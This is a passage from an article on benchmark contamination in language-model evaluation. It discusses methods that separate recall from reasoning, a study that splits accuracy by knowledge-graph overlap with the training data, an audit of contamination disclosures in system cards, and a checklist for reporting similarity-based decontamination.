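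Another approach is to put the facts in the prompt. *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (2025) extracts facts from a reasoning model's solution and gives them to the model under test. With these facts, base models did better than reasoning models relying on memory. If supplying the facts removed a reasoning method's advantage, that would suggest the method mainly helped with recall. But a list of relevant facts is also a hint, because choosing which facts matter is part of solving the problem.

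In *SynthWorlds*, Gu and Bhat (2025) build two sets of documents with the same structure, one about real entities and one about invented ones, and set matching tasks on both. A gain on the invented set can't come from memorised facts about the real world. But it is also weak evidence that the model can use real chemistry, which a science benchmark is meant to test.

All these tests treat knowledge and reasoning as more separable than they may be. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that a model can have the facts it needs and still answer from superficial cues. Such a model would score full marks on a knowledge checklist, but the score wouldn't show how it reached its answers.

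### Scores by degree of overlap

Grouping test items by their overlap with the training data requires no extra training. Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, did this for a medical model. They generated questions from a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts such as which drug may treat which disease. Training questions used chains of one to three links, and test questions used chains of two to five. They grouped the test questions by the longest run of links each shared with a training question.

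Accuracy was 82.0 percent with no shared links and 78.4 percent with three. Kansal and Jha take this as evidence that the model learned to combine facts instead of memorising chains. The result counts against a large benefit from repeated chains, but only 1 percent of the 3,675 test questions, about 37, shared three links. The 95 percent margin of error for accuracy on those questions is 13 points, so the test could easily miss a benefit of several points.

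The groups may also differ in difficulty, since a question that shares three links must have a chain of at least three links. Comparing each group's gain over the starting model would be fairer than comparing final accuracy. Even equal gains wouldn't rule out leakage, because training on copies of half of MuSR raised scores just as much on the other half.

### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge these comparisons only if the developer describes them, and current reports omit much of the necessary information. Angulo and colleagues audited 38 documents, including benchmark papers, third-party evaluations and system cards (developers' reports on their own models). For the first capability score in each document, coders looked for eight items, such as the test conditions and the controls for each type of contamination. The documents fully reported 11 percent of these items and omitted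 60 percent. None of the 12 system cards fully reported any of the eight.

These rates are rough because the coders' chance-corrected agreement was low, from 0.00 to 0.35 depending on the field. The lowest values are partly due to how rarely anyone reports the information. For source documents, the coders gave the same code 79 percent of the time, but nearly every code was "absent", so chance could explain the match. For controls on what a model could look up during the test, they agreed on only 55 percent of documents. One of the researchers settled the disagreements.

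For a semantic-similarity filter, a report should give:

- the embedding model and its version
- the fields compared and the length of any chunks
- the cut-off and how the developer chose it, preferably with the scores of known duplicates
- the number of items flagged, reviewed and removed for each benchmark
- the judge's model, prompt and definition of a duplicate, with its error rates on pairs labelled by people
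- the benchmark results after training with the borderline items removed and again with them restored

The last item, restoring the 102 samples that Ubukata removed, requires another training run but directly tests whether the choice of cut-off matters. If D-CoT's MMLU-Pro score barely changed, the exact cut-off would matter little to the result. A clear rise would suggest that those samples contained something useful for the test, and that similar samples just below the cut-off might have contributed to the published gain.
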